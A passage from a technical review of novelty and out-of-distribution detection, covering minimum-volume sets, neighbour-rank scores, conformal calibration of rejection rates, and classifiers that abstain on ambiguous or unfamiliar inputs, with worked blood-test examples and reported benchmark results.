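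In their main test, they drew 1,000 points from two round Gaussian clusters in the plane and looked for the smallest region with 95 percent of the mass. The formula above requires ν to exceed about 0.20 for these data. The standard machine, with ν = 0.05, did poorly even when they chose its bandwidth by comparing the result with the true region. Their version did better over a wide range of bandwidths, including when its bandwidth was chosen without using the true region.

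Thomas and colleagues also compared their method with a kernel density estimate on 500 points from a similar mixture in two to eight dimensions. The two performed about equally in two and three dimensions, but the density estimate got worse much faster as more dimensions were added. However, they set the density cut-off on the same 500 points they had used to fit the estimate. Some of the gap therefore probably arises because each point's own kernel raises the estimated density at that point, and would disappear if the cut-off were set on held-out data.

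The volume estimates limit the method to about ten dimensions. In the two-dimensional version of this mixture, roughly a third of the 10,000 uniform points land in the true region. In eight dimensions only about 25 do, so the estimated volume is typically off by about 20 percent.

### Ranking inputs by distance to their neighbours

The distances between inputs are enough to rank them by density, without a density formula or a volume estimate. If the K-th nearest of n training inputs is at distance R from x, a ball of radius R around x holds about K/n of the probability mass. In d dimensions the ball's volume is proportional to R^d, so the density at x is roughly proportional to K/(nR^d), which falls as R grows.

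Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, turn these distances into ranks. Let R(x) be the distance from x to its K-th nearest training input, not counting x itself. Their score for a new input x is

p̂_K(x) = (1/n) × the number of training inputs x_i with R(x) ≤ R(x_i).

If x is farther from its neighbours than 97 percent of the training inputs are from theirs, the score is 0.03. The model refuses x when the score is at most δ. A training input doesn't count as its own neighbour, so this method avoids the problem that each point's own bump caused for the density estimate.

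As the sample grows, the score converges to the share of P with a density no higher than that at x. In the blood-test example, the score for a reading of 1.96 converges to 0.05, because 5 percent of patients have readings at least as far from 0. This limit is a p-value, so it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for inputs from P. Refusing the inputs whose p-value is below δ therefore refuses a share δ of P and leaves the minimum-volume set. Root and colleagues' proof assumes that the density is smooth without flat stretches and that K grows at a suitable rate, such as n^(2/5). If the designer knows the density of the outliers, the same construction works with the ratio of the two densities.

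Scoring a new input requires measuring its distance to every training input. To save time, Root and colleagues train a kernel model to reproduce the ranking. They sort the training inputs into three groups by score and train the model on pairs from different groups to rank the input from the denser part of the data higher. They set the cut-off from the model's outputs on the training inputs and prove that the resulting region also converges to the minimum-volume set.

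Their experiments used eight datasets with 3 to 36 features, and 2,000 familiar inputs for training. The datasets included network attacks, medical measurements and satellite images. For the four datasets where the methods differed most, the table gives the chance that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar input. The neighbour ranks here use the average distance to several neighbours. Isolation forest, another common method, scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the rest.

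| Dataset | Learned ranking | Neighbour ranks | Isolation forest | One-class machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 84% | 75% | 86% | 68% |
| Forest cover | 93% | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| Satellite images | 89% | 88% | 81% | 77% |
| Email traffic | 93% | 90% | 87% | 75% |

Isolation forest was slightly ahead on the thyroid data, although Root and colleagues describe their method as superior on all eight datasets. They consider the learned ranking only marginally better than plain neighbour ranks. Its clearer advantage is speed, since it scored the test data in between a third and a sixtieth of the time. They say the one-class machine scored low because it approximates a single level set, while this measure tests the ranking at every level. That agrees with Vert and Vert's result, because a function that is flat above 2λ cannot rank the inputs there.

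Neighbour distances also have the drawbacks of the volume they stand in for. If one feature is recorded in units a thousand times smaller, it dominates every distance. For the instrument with 1,000 channels, two ordinary readings are about 44.7 apart, but the all-zero reading of a dead instrument is only about 31.6 from each. Neighbour distances, like density, therefore rank the dead instrument's reading as more familiar than any real one, and more data would not change this.

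### Networks that learn the features

Distances between pixel values are a poor guide to what images show. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog whose fur looks like that of a particular cat. The dog can be closer to that cat in pixel values than some breeds of cat are to each other. Deep methods therefore measure distance in the features of a neural network. A kernel fixes the feature map in advance, whereas deep one-class classification learns it as part of the objective.

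Deep SVDD, the best-known of these, replaces the fixed map Φ in support vector data description with a network φ. Its simplest form trains the network to minimise the average of ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² over the training inputs, plus a penalty on large weights. It then scores a new input x by the distance between φ(x) and c.

Without further restrictions, this objective has a useless solution in which the network maps every input to c. Every distance is then zero, so the first term is at its minimum. This happens, for example, when the weights in the last layer are zero and the constant term, or bias, is c. Outliers then get the same score as familiar inputs, so any cut-off either accepts everything or refuses everything. The objective therefore does not lead to a minimum-volume set, since its best solution can accept the entire input space.

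Removing the bias terms and fixing c away from zero blocks this solution, because a network whose weights are all zero then outputs zero instead of c. But units that level off at a maximum value can still act as constants, so they are unsuitable for such networks. A milder form of the problem remains, because the network lowers its loss by ignoring any feature that varies among familiar inputs, and some of those features might reveal an outlier. A low training loss is therefore not evidence that the accepted region is small.

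#### Neighbour distances in a classifier's features

A designer can avoid this collapse by using features from a network trained for another purpose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) took the features from just before the last layer of an image classifier and rescaled each feature vector to length 1. They then scored a new image by its distance to the k-th nearest training image and set the cut-off so that the model accepted 95 percent of familiar images. Distances without the rescaling worked poorly.

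With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and five collections of other images as outliers, the average pass rates in 2022 were:

| Score | Standard training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58% | – |
| Distance to a fitted Gaussian for each class | 38% | 17% |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 29% | 11% |

Contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, reduced the pass rate more than switching from Gaussians to neighbours did. Pass rates also varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of outlier. With standard training, the Gaussian method accepted 9 percent of house-number images and neighbour distances accepted 28 percent, but on photographs of places they accepted 84 and 48 percent. When the outliers came from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs, neighbour distances accepted 39 percent even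 with contrastive training.

The 2025 experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and colleagues also suggest that the features matter more than the score. Neighbour distances cannot separate images that the network maps to the same place, such as the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. Even with unlimited data, a method based on these distances would at best find the smallest region in feature space, and it would accept every image whose features fall inside that region.

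A network often fits its training images more tightly than new images of the same kind, so the new images tend to lie farther from their neighbours. If a designer sets the cut-off on the training images, the model may therefore refuse more of these new images than intended.

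## Guaranteeing how often familiar inputs are refused

Conformal calibration sets the cut-off on separate data, which avoids the excess refusals that come from setting it on the training inputs. It works with any score and keeps the average false rejection rate at or below δ for every distribution P and every sample size.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a score s on the training data, with lower values for less familiar inputs.
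2. Draw n further inputs from P, called the calibration set, and compute their scores.
3. For a new input x, compute p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1).
4. Refuse x when p(x) ≤ δ.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) calls p(x) a conformal p-value. It is small when few calibration inputs look at least as unfamiliar as x. Root and colleagues' neighbour ranks are similar, but they count training inputs instead, and their refusal rate approaches the right value only as the sample grows.

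With n = 199 and δ = 0.05, the model refuses every input x whose score s(x) is below the tenth smallest calibration score. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is greater than 0.05 when n is less than 19, so with fewer than 19 calibration points the model would never refuse anything at this δ.

### Proof from exchangeability

Random quantities are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from P. The designer fitted the score on other data, so if the new input comes from P, its score and the n calibration scores are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, and p(x) is that rank divided by n + 1. Let k be (n + 1)δ rounded down to a whole number. The model refuses the input when the rank is k or less, which has probability k/(n + 1) ≤ δ. For n = 199 and δ = 0.05, the probability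 of refusal is 10/200 = 0.05.

Ties can only lower the refusal rate. For each of the n + 1 inputs, count how many of the n + 1 scores are at or below its own. At most k inputs can have a count of k or less, because the count for the highest-scoring of them includes them all. The new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that its count is k or less is at most k/(n + 1). The proof therefore also covers distributions with atoms or without a density.

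The proof requires a score that does not depend on the calibration set. If a designer tries ten bandwidths on that set, keeps the one with the smallest accepted region, and then sets the cut-off on the same data, the proof no longer applies.

### The average and the calibration set in hand

The 5 percent refusal rate is an average over possible calibration sets, but a designer usually has only one. For a continuous score, the share of P that scores below a randomly drawn input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true refusal rate is therefore the tenth smallest of 199 independent uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation about 0.015. About one calibration set in ten gives a true refusal rate above 7 percent.

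In general the distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), and Bates and colleagues note that its relative spread is roughly 1/√(nδ). A smaller δ therefore requires more calibration data for the same relative accuracy. With 1,999 points and δ = 0.05, the standard deviation falls to half a percentage point.

A designer who wants a guarantee for the calibration set in hand can use a lower cut-off. If n = 199 and the model refuses only inputs that score below the sixth smallest calibration score, the true refusal rate exceeds 5 percent for only about 6 percent of calibration sets. The model then refuses 3 percent of familiar inputs on average instead of 5, but it also accepts more outliers. Statisticians have studied regions with this kind of guarantee, called tolerance regions, since the 1940s.

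Bates and colleagues replace each p-value with a larger one so that the guarantee holds for all budgets δ at once. With 1,000 calibration points and 90 percent confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The designer can then change δ after seeing the calibration data.

#### Many inputs, one calibration set

The p-values of different inputs depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set can make them all too small at once. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in testing many inputs. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, tests whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that for large samples, with three test inputs per calibration input, a version designed to have a 5 percent false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5 percent.

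However, they prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the expected share of familiar inputs among those the model refuses, which matters to whoever has to review the refusals. For m inputs and a target share q, the procedure finds the largest j for which at least j inputs have p-values of jq/m or less, and refuses those inputs.

This can require a lot of calibration data. With 1,000 inputs, q = 0.1 and 199 calibration points, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so the procedure refuses nothing unless at least 50 inputs have p-values that low. If one blood test in a thousand comes from a faulty machine, the procedure will almost never refuse anything. Refusing a single input would require a p-value of at most 0.0001, which is possible only with at least 9,999 calibration points.

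### What the guarantee leaves open

Calibration controls the mass of the accepted region but not its volume. If the designer of the blood-test model mistakenly scores readings by their distance from 0 instead of their closeness to it, the model still refuses 5 percent of patients on average, but the refused patients are the most typical ones. Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, give the more extreme example of a method that accepts everything with probability 1 − δ and nothing otherwise. This method, which is the biased coin from El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game, meets the guarantee exactly.

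The guarantee also does not limit the pass rate, because the proof does not involve Q. More calibration data would not change that.

Refusal rates can differ between subgroups. With the two unequal clusters, the smallest region refused patients with the rarer condition far more often. Calibrating a score based on the exact density would give nearly the same result. A designer who knows the groups can calibrate each one separately.

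The guarantee no longer holds if the target distribution drifts. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* states that it is critical for the training, calibration and test data to come from the same distribution. If the blood analyser starts to add 1 to every reading, a model that accepts −1.96 to 1.96 refuses 17 percent of patients. If the spread of the readings halves instead, the model refuses only about one patient in 10,000, so a low refusal rate is not evidence that P has stayed the same.

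Outliers in the calibration set cause a similar problem. If ten of the 199 calibration readings come from a faulty machine and have the lowest scores, the cut-off is the score of a faulty reading, and the model may refuse very few patients.

### Adding near-minimum volume

A good score makes the accepted region smaller without weakening the guarantee. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets*, Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2013) used a kernel density estimate as the score and proved that the resulting region approaches the minimum-volume set.

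Their method doesn't hold out any data. To test an input x, it adds x to the n training inputs, fits the density estimate to all n + 1, and ranks x among them by estimated density. If x comes from P, the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable and the fit doesn't depend on their order, so the same proof applies. The rule is slightly more lenient because it keeps an input whose p-value equals the cut-off. With n = 199 and δ = 0.05, it refuses 4.5 percent of familiar inputs on average.

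Refitting the estimate for every x is slow, but Lei and colleagues found a shortcut. Let p̂ be the ordinary density estimate from the n training inputs, and let t be its k-th smallest value at those inputs. For a kernel that falls from its peak K(0) to zero, the conformal region C satisfies

{p̂ ≥ t} ⊂ C ⊂ {p̂ ≥ t − K(0)/(nh^d)}.

The amount subtracted on the right is the height of one bump, which cancels the advantage each training input gets from its own bump. The larger region needs only one fit, and it keeps the guarantee because it contains C.

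The rate of convergence depends on the smoothness β of the density and the margin exponent κ, as it did for Rigollet and Vert. Here the density must be neither too flat nor too steep near the threshold. With a suitable bandwidth, the volume on which the conformal region and the minimum-volume set disagree is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(log n / n)^(κβ/(2β+d)) + (log n / n)^(1/2).

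In the common case κ = 1, the first term dominates and matches the best rate for a known density threshold, so having to estimate the threshold doesn't slow convergence. If the smoothness assumptions are false, the region may be too large, but the bound on refusals still holds.

Lei and colleagues choose the bandwidth that gives the smallest region on half of the data, then build the final region from the other half. An earlier version of the paper, *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions* (2011), also describes a method that uses all the data for both steps. With that method and m candidate bandwidths, each region may exclude only a share δ/m of familiar inputs. For ten candidates and δ = 0.05, that share is 0.5 percent, which usually makes the region much too large.

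The experiment tested the method on an L-shaped mixture of two Gaussians in the plane with δ = 0.1. The smallest region that holds 90 percent of the mass has an area of 28.0. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

| Region | Refused, n = 200 | Area, n = 200 | Refused, n = 1,000 | Area, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 10.3% | 34.3 | 10.0% | 31.1 |
| Larger approximation | 10.0% | 36.9 | 9.3% | 34.1 |
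| Smaller approximation | 11.8% | 34.1 | 10.4% | 32.2 |
| Neighbour distances, uncalibrated | 13.3% | 28.2 | 11.9% | 28.0 |

The neighbour method's region holds less than 90 percent of the mass, even though its area looks ideal. In three dimensions, the conformal region was 44 percent larger than the ideal region at n = 200 and 19 percent larger at n = 1,000. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the volume can be poor in higher dimensions.

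They also applied the method to data on breast tumours, with nine features reduced to two. They built 95 percent regions from 358 benign cases, then tested them on 100 other benign cases and 241 malignant ones. All three regions refused about 5 percent of the new benign cases, but the share of malignant cases they accepted varied about tenfold: 0.4 percent for the smaller approximation, 1.4 percent for the conformal region and 4.2 percent for the larger approximation.

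### Regions of outputs and regions of inputs

Several papers in 2025 studied how small a conformal region can be. They mostly concern a different use of the method, in which a model receives an input x and returns a set of plausible outputs y, such as a range for a patient's blood pressure next week. The size of this set shows how precise the prediction is, not whether x is familiar. But some of the theorems concern a single distribution with no input to condition on, so they apply equally well to regions of inputs.

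Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) prove an impossibility theorem in *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets*. It applies to any method on the line that keeps the average refusal rate at or below δ for every distribution P. For any ε below δ, there is some P for which the expected length of the region the method accepts is at least that of the smallest region with mass 1 − δ + ε. Since ε can be close to δ, in the worst case the method must accept nearly the whole support.

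Suppose one distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and another is uniform on a million tiny pieces scattered at random over that interval, with a total length of 0.01. A sample of 199 inputs would almost always look the same from either. A method that accepts 95 percent of the first distribution must therefore accept about 95 percent of the interval in both cases, although a length of 0.0095 would be enough for the scattered one. Lei and colleagues' rate doesn't contradict this, because their smoothness assumptions exclude distributions like the scattered one.

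Gao and colleagues therefore compare their region only with unions of k intervals. They use half of the data to find k intervals that hold the required share and have nearly the smallest total length, using a dynamic programme whose running time grows like n³. They then build a nested family of sets around these intervals, score each input by how many of the sets contain it, and calibrate the score on the other half. For every P, the refusal rate is at most δ on average. With high probability, the region is no longer than the best k intervals with slightly more mass than 1 − δ. The extra mass is of order √(log n / n), which is about 0.03 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. If the density has at most k peaks, the best k intervals form a minimum-volume set, so k = 2 is enough for the clusters at −4 and 4.

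Finding the smallest ball is computationally hard in higher dimensions, but *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* gives an approximate algorithm. Gao and colleagues use it to fit an ellipsoid to half of the data, then score each input by how far the ellipsoid must expand or shrink about its centre to reach that input. Calibrating this score on the other half gives the usual limit on refusals and preserves the algorithm's bound on volume relative to the smallest ball. Their later algorithm for confidence ellipsoids also leads to a conformal method.

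*Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression* (Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) also learns the set's shape from the data. It fits sets of the form ‖M(x − c)‖_p ≤ 1, where c is the centre, M sets the scale and direction, and p sets the shape. The set is an ellipsoid for p = 2, has the flat sides of a diamond for p = 1, and is close to a box for large p. On Gaussian data, where an ellipsoid is optimal, the fitted p was 1.98. Fitting the set needs no outputs, so a designer could fit one to inputs and rescale it on held-out data. However, the optimisation is nonconvex and may not find the smallest set. The paper's method for training the predictor and the set together applies only to regression.

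Le Bars and Humbert bound the length of prediction intervals, but part of their argument applies to any fixed score. The accepted regions at different cut-offs are nested, and calibration picks the smallest one that holds slightly more than the required share of the calibration set. With 2,000 calibration points and δ = 0.05, we can be 95 percent confident that the chosen region is no larger than the one the same score would give at a true mass of 98.1 percent. This bound only compares regions from the same score, so calibration cannot correct a score that ranks inputs poorly.

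A formula from *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* separates the two sources of extra volume. For a single distribution with density threshold γ and smallest volume μ*, an accepted region G satisfies

μ(G) − μ* = (P(G) − α)/γ + S/γ,

where S is the amount by which the excess mass of G at level γ falls short of the maximum. Calibration controls the first term, and the second depends on how well the score ranks inputs near the edge. For standard exponential waiting times, the equal-tailed interval has the right mass, so its first term is zero. Its S is 0.033 and γ is 0.05, which accounts for the whole excess length of 0.67. If the score is perfect but the calibration set makes the refusal rate 1.5 percentage points too low, the first term adds about 0.3 to the length.

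Most of that paper is about achieving the right coverage for outputs at every value of x, which cannot be done exactly without assumptions about the distribution. A rule that limits only the overall refusal rate under P avoids this difficulty, because it involves controlling a single probability mass.

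## Combining the region with the classifier's own risk of error

A calibrated minimum-volume set limits how often the model refuses familiar inputs, but the model can still be wrong on the inputs it accepts. In the earlier example of two equally common conditions, with clusters at −1 and 1, readings near 0 have the highest density, but the classifier can do little better than guess there. The extreme readings have the lowest density and are the easiest to label, so refusing the 5 percent of patients with the lowest-density readings raises the error rate among the rest.

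| Rule | Readings refused | Error rate on accepted patients |
|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | None | 15.9% |
| Low-density rejection | More than 2.65 from 0 | 16.7% |
| Chow's rule | Within 0.10 of 0 | 14.2% |

Under Chow's rule (1970), the classifier refuses to predict at x when its expected loss there, the conditional risk r(x), exceeds the loss ε assigned to refusing. This minimizes the expected loss. If every wrong label has a loss of 1, r(x) is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. In the example, r(x) is 1/(1 + e^(2|x|)). At ε = 0.2, the model refuses to predict for the third of patients whose readings are within 0.69 of the midpoint, and it misclassifies 6.8 percent of the others.

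The formula for r contains no density, so Chow's rule accepts a reading of 20. A model that receives readings from both ambiguous patients and faulty machines needs a rule that accounts for both.

### One score for both kinds of refusal

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best such rule for a designer who knows all the distributions. Let p_in and p_out be the densities of P and Q, and let π be the share of test inputs that are outliers. Refusing a familiar input costs ε₁, predicting on an outlier costs ε₂, and refusing an outlier costs some smaller amount ε₃. At x, the two options cost, up to a common factor,

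- predict: (1 − π) p_in(x) r(x) + π p_out(x) ε₂;
- refuse: (1 − π) p_in(x) ε₁ + π p_out(x) ε₃.

Dividing both by (1 − π) p_in(x) shows that refusing is cheaper when s(x) > ε₁, where

s(x) = r(x) + λ · p_out(x)/p_in(x) and λ = (ε₂ − ε₃) π/(1 − π).

The paper writes μ for the multiplier λ. At λ = 0 the score gives Chow's rule, and as λ grows the ranking approaches the likelihood-ratio test for outliers. Where P has zero density the score is infinite, so the model always refuses to predict. El-Yaniv and Nisenson had to add those inputs to the core in a separate step.

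Suppose one blood test in a thousand comes from a machine whose readings are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and making a prediction from one of those readings is as bad as a wrong diagnosis. With ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₃ = 0, the model refuses readings within 0.69 of the midpoint or more than 4.66 from it. If the machine produces one test in ten, these distances become 0.77 and 2.98. The inner boundary moves as well as the outer one because a reading near the midpoint could also have come from the machine.

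Accepting the inputs with a low score gives a minimum-volume set if r(x) is the same everywhere and outliers come from the reference measure μ. In that case p_out is also constant, so s(x) depends on x only through 1/p_in(x), and the inputs with a low score are those with a high density. The assumption that r(x) is constant is badly wrong for the clusters at −1 and 1, but it does almost no harm for those at −4 and 4, where the risk exceeds 1 percent only within 0.57 of the midpoint and low-density rejection refuses those readings anyway.

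*Open-Category Classification*, a 2018 proposal on an AI alignment forum, leads to a similar rule. It adds a penalty to the classifier's training loss for the share of the input space that it assigns to known classes. Suppose the penalty is t per unit of volume, and answering "unknown" on a familiar input is penalized as much as a wrong label. Assigning x to a known class then gives a lower expected loss than answering "unknown" when r(x) + t/p_in(x) < 1, which is the two-part score with uniform outliers and ε₁ = 1. With ε₁ = 1, the model never refuses because of ambiguity alone.

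The proposal includes no experiments, and much of it is about how to compute the volume. That is easy for a decision tree, whose leaves are boxes, but hard for a neural network on images. One suggestion is to measure volume in an autoencoder's compressed representation, though the result then depends on that representation. A commenter on the post adds that the penalty has to be a separate term, because if it multiplied the loss, a classifier could reach zero loss by calling everything unknown.

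#### Limits instead of costs

Costs are hard to set when a misdiagnosis and a refusal have no common unit. Franc and colleagues therefore also consider a designer who limits the false rejection rate and the pass rate and, within those limits, minimises the selective risk, which is the error rate on the familiar inputs the model accepts. Each limit adds a term with its own multiplier to the objective, and collecting the terms at x gives a threshold on the same score. This version doesn't require knowing π. A third version limits the share of outliers among accepted inputs instead of the pass rate and leads to the same family of rules.

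An experiment compared four rules on an artificial problem with three classes, centred at −1, 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The outliers are normal with mean 3 and variance 0.2, so they fall where familiar inputs are densest. The designer wants to accept at least 70 percent of familiar inputs and at most 20 percent of outliers. The smallest region containing 70 percent of familiar inputs would accept about 89 percent of the outliers.

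| Score | Selective risk | Chance of ranking an outlier as more suspicious than a familiar input |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio only | 0.157 | 88% |
| Risk plus 0.2 times the ratio | 0.143 | 86% |
| Risk only | Cannot meet the limits | 76% |
| Both scores, multiplier chosen for the task | 0.133 | 88% |

The last rule includes the other three as special cases, so it could not have done worse than them. The more useful finding is that the best outlier detector has the highest selective risk of the three rules that meet the limits. A benchmark that measures only outlier detection would have ranked it joint first.

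The gains on real images were much smaller. Franc and colleagues combined softmax confidence with neighbour distances and required the model to accept 80 percent of familiar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the selective risk was 0.676 percent for softmax confidence, 0.665 percent for neighbour distances and 0.652 percent for the combination. The difference between the last two is about one accepted image in 7,700. On each of the two standard measures, the combination matched the better of its two parts. Their results for handwritten digits include exceptions to their claim that the combinations are better than every other method on all metrics. When the outliers were images of clothing, a single-score method called REACT ranked them better than either combination.

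Tuning λ also requires validation data that include outliers. A designer who has none must guess the multiplier as well as Q.

#### Plugging in estimates

In concurrent work, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) derived the same kind of rule in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, for a designer who limits the share of all test inputs the model may refuse. They interpret it as a confidence threshold that varies from input to input. With ε₁ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the model accepts an input that is equally likely under P and Q only if its top-label probability is at least 0.9. If the input is three times as likely under Q as under P, the model refuses it however confident the classifier is. A fixed confidence threshold can therefore lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, even when the outliers are just new classes of the same kind of object.

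Their plug-in method replaces the two unknown quantities with estimates. Let ŝ(x) be an estimate of p_in(x)/p_out(x), and p̂(y|x) the estimated label probabilities. The extra cost compared with the optimal rule is at most four times the average of

Σ_y |p(y|x) − p̂(y|x)| + |p_in(x)/(p_in(x) + p_out(x)) − ŝ(x)/(1 + ŝ(x))|,

where the average is over an equal mixture of P and Q. The second term is the error in estimating the probability that an input from this mixture is familiar.

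A designer with no outliers can't check this bound, because half of the average is over Q. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest using any existing outlier score for ŝ when only familiar data are available. Most such scores are meant to rank inputs and need not be close to a density ratio in size, but rescaling one term of the sum changes which inputs the model refuses. An earlier method by Xia and Bouganis multiplies the two scores. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the optimal rule does not have this form, and report that their own method is competitive with Xia and Bouganis's on image benchmarks.

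### A region for each class

When a model refuses based on a single score, the score does not show whether the input was ambiguous or unfamiliar. A designer can separate these cases by building a region A_k for each class k and allowing label k only when the input x lies in A_k. If exactly one label is allowed, the model predicts it. If several are allowed, the input is ambiguous, and if none is, the input is unfamiliar.

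For the clusters at −1 and 1, the smallest regions containing 95 percent of each class run from −2.96 to 0.96 and from −0.96 to 2.96. About 46 percent of patients fall in the overlap, and 2.5 percent fall outside both regions. The model gives the rest a single label, which is wrong 4.8 percent of the time. With the clusters at −4 and 4, the regions don't overlap, and a reading of 0 lies outside both, so the model reports it as unfamiliar.

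Guan and Tibshirani choose the regions A_k to minimise the average number of labels the model allows, while requiring each A_k to contain a share 1 − δ of class k. They take the average under a weighting of the input space with density w, and this weighting serves as the reference measure. Each A_k is then a minimum-volume set for its class, with volume measured by w. It contains x when f_k(x)/w(x) is high enough, where f_k is the density of class k.

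If the weighting w is constant, each region is the densest part of its class, regardless of where the other classes lie. If w is the density of the training data, f_k/w is proportional to the probability of label k given x, and the regions can extend indefinitely, like the regions where a classifier is confident. Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS, uses the density of the test data, including any outliers, because this minimises the average number of wrong labels that the model allows on test inputs.

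BCOPS learns the ratio for class k by training an ordinary classifier to distinguish that class's training examples from unlabelled test inputs. It then splits the data to compute conformal p-values, which guarantee that each class's region covers the required share of that class.

They compared the three weightings on a problem with ten features. Two classes differ only in the first feature, with means 0 and 3, and the outliers resemble class 1 except that their second feature has a mean of 3. With δ = 0.05, the results were:

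| Weighting | Outliers refused | Familiar inputs given only their correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 46% | 57% |
| Training density | 20% | 94% |
| Test density (BCOPS) | 84% | 95% |

With the constant weighting, the region for class 1 is roughly a ball of radius 4.3 around the origin. The nine uninformative features make it so wide that it contains about half of class 2. Weighting by the training density avoids this problem, but it gives weight only to the features that separate the known classes, so it largely ignores the second feature.

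In a test on handwritten digits, the training data contained only 0 to 5. BCOPS was the best at refusing 6 to 9. The constant weighting, which uses density alone, was the worst even at novelty rejection, apparently because the features that separate known digits also help to reveal new ones. On the known digits, weighting by the training density did slightly better than BCOPS.

The largest test used about 180,000 network connections for training and a similar number for testing. About 3.5 percent of the test connections were attacks of types absent from the training data. An ordinary random forest labelled 99.999 percent of the familiar connections correctly but labelled more than half of the new attacks as normal. BCOPS refused to classify 97.3 percent of the new attacks and still labelled 99.941 percent of the familiar connections correctly.

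These gains require a batch of test inputs that already contains the outliers. For a single new input, Guan and Tibshirani suggest the weighting w(x) = max(f(x), c), where f is the training density and c is a constant, but they do not test it. The regions then depend on the label probabilities where data are plentiful and on the density of each class where data are sparse.

#### Limiting each class's error

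Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, also use a region for each class and separately limit the share of each class left out, but they minimise only the probability of the overlap. For the clusters at −1 and 1 with limits of 5 percent, the best regions are everything below 0.645 and everything above −0.645. The overlap holds 31 percent of patients instead of 46 percent. However, the regions are half-lines, so the model labels a reading of 20 as condition B. If an input lies in neither region, their rule assigns it to one of the classes by convention, so the method provides only ambiguity rejection.

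If the regions come from a family with VC dimension d, the excess overlap is of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, and no method can do better in the worst case. The learned regions may exceed the error limits by a similar amount. In some problems, requiring errors strictly below the limits can make every input ambiguous. Kalan and colleagues remove the excess error on average by randomising. With a small probability, they replace a class's region with the whole input space.

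On spinal measurements from 310 patients, the best neural network trained for this objective classified 26 percent of test patients as ambiguous, compared with 35 percent for a 2014 method by Lei that thresholds estimated label probabilities. Each figure varied by 10 percentage points or more between runs. The difference was clearer on 19,020 simulated telescope events, with 43 percent ambiguous for the network and 60 percent for Lei's method. Error rates for each class were close to the 5 percent limits but sometimes above them.

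### Comparing distances to trimmed classes

The trust score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, uses class regions to check a classifier that already exists. It first removes the share of each class's training examples with the lowest density, judged by the distance to the tenth nearest neighbour. What remains approximates a minimum-volume set for that class. The score is

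distance from x to the nearest other class / distance from x to the predicted class.

A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one.

For the clusters at −4 and 4, with regions that hold 95 percent of each class, the score is 1 at the midpoint, 2.9 at a reading of 1, and 1.6 at a reading of 20. The score falls back towards 1 far from the data because the two distances become nearly equal. With a cut-off of 2, the model would refuse readings within 0.68 of the midpoint and those more than 13.96 from it. The outer boundary is ten standard deviations beyond the centre of a cluster, so the score is weak at rejecting novel inputs.

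Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a high score implies that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score implies that it disagrees. The proof assumes that if one class's trimmed region is clearly closer to the input, that class is also more probable. A high score does not guarantee that the prediction is right, since even the best possible classifier errs on ambiguous inputs. The error in estimating the trimmed regions depends on the dimension of the surface near which the data lie, and this dimension can be far smaller than the number of features.

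On five small datasets, the trust score identified both correct and incorrect predictions more reliably than the classifier's own confidence. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image collections, the trust score brought little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. They also skipped the trimming step on the images, where it did not help, so the image results are not evidence for trimming to a high-density set.

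### Learning where the classifier goes wrong

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) treats refusal as a hypothesis test of whether the classifier's prediction at x is correct or wrong. Let p_c and p_w be the densities of the inputs that the classifier gets right and wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is p_c(x)/p_w(x).

If all inputs come from P, then p_c is proportional to p_in(1 − r) and p_w to p_in r. The density cancels, and the ratio gives the same ranking as Chow's rule. If a share π are outliers and every prediction on an outlier counts as wrong, the odds of an error at x are

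[r(x) + k · p_out(x)/p_in(x)] / (1 − r(x)), with k = π/(1 − π).

Refusing when these odds exceed T is equivalent to refusing when r(x) + k/(1 + T) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) exceeds T/(1 + T), which is again the two-part rule. The formulation changes what the designer estimates but not the family of optimal rules.

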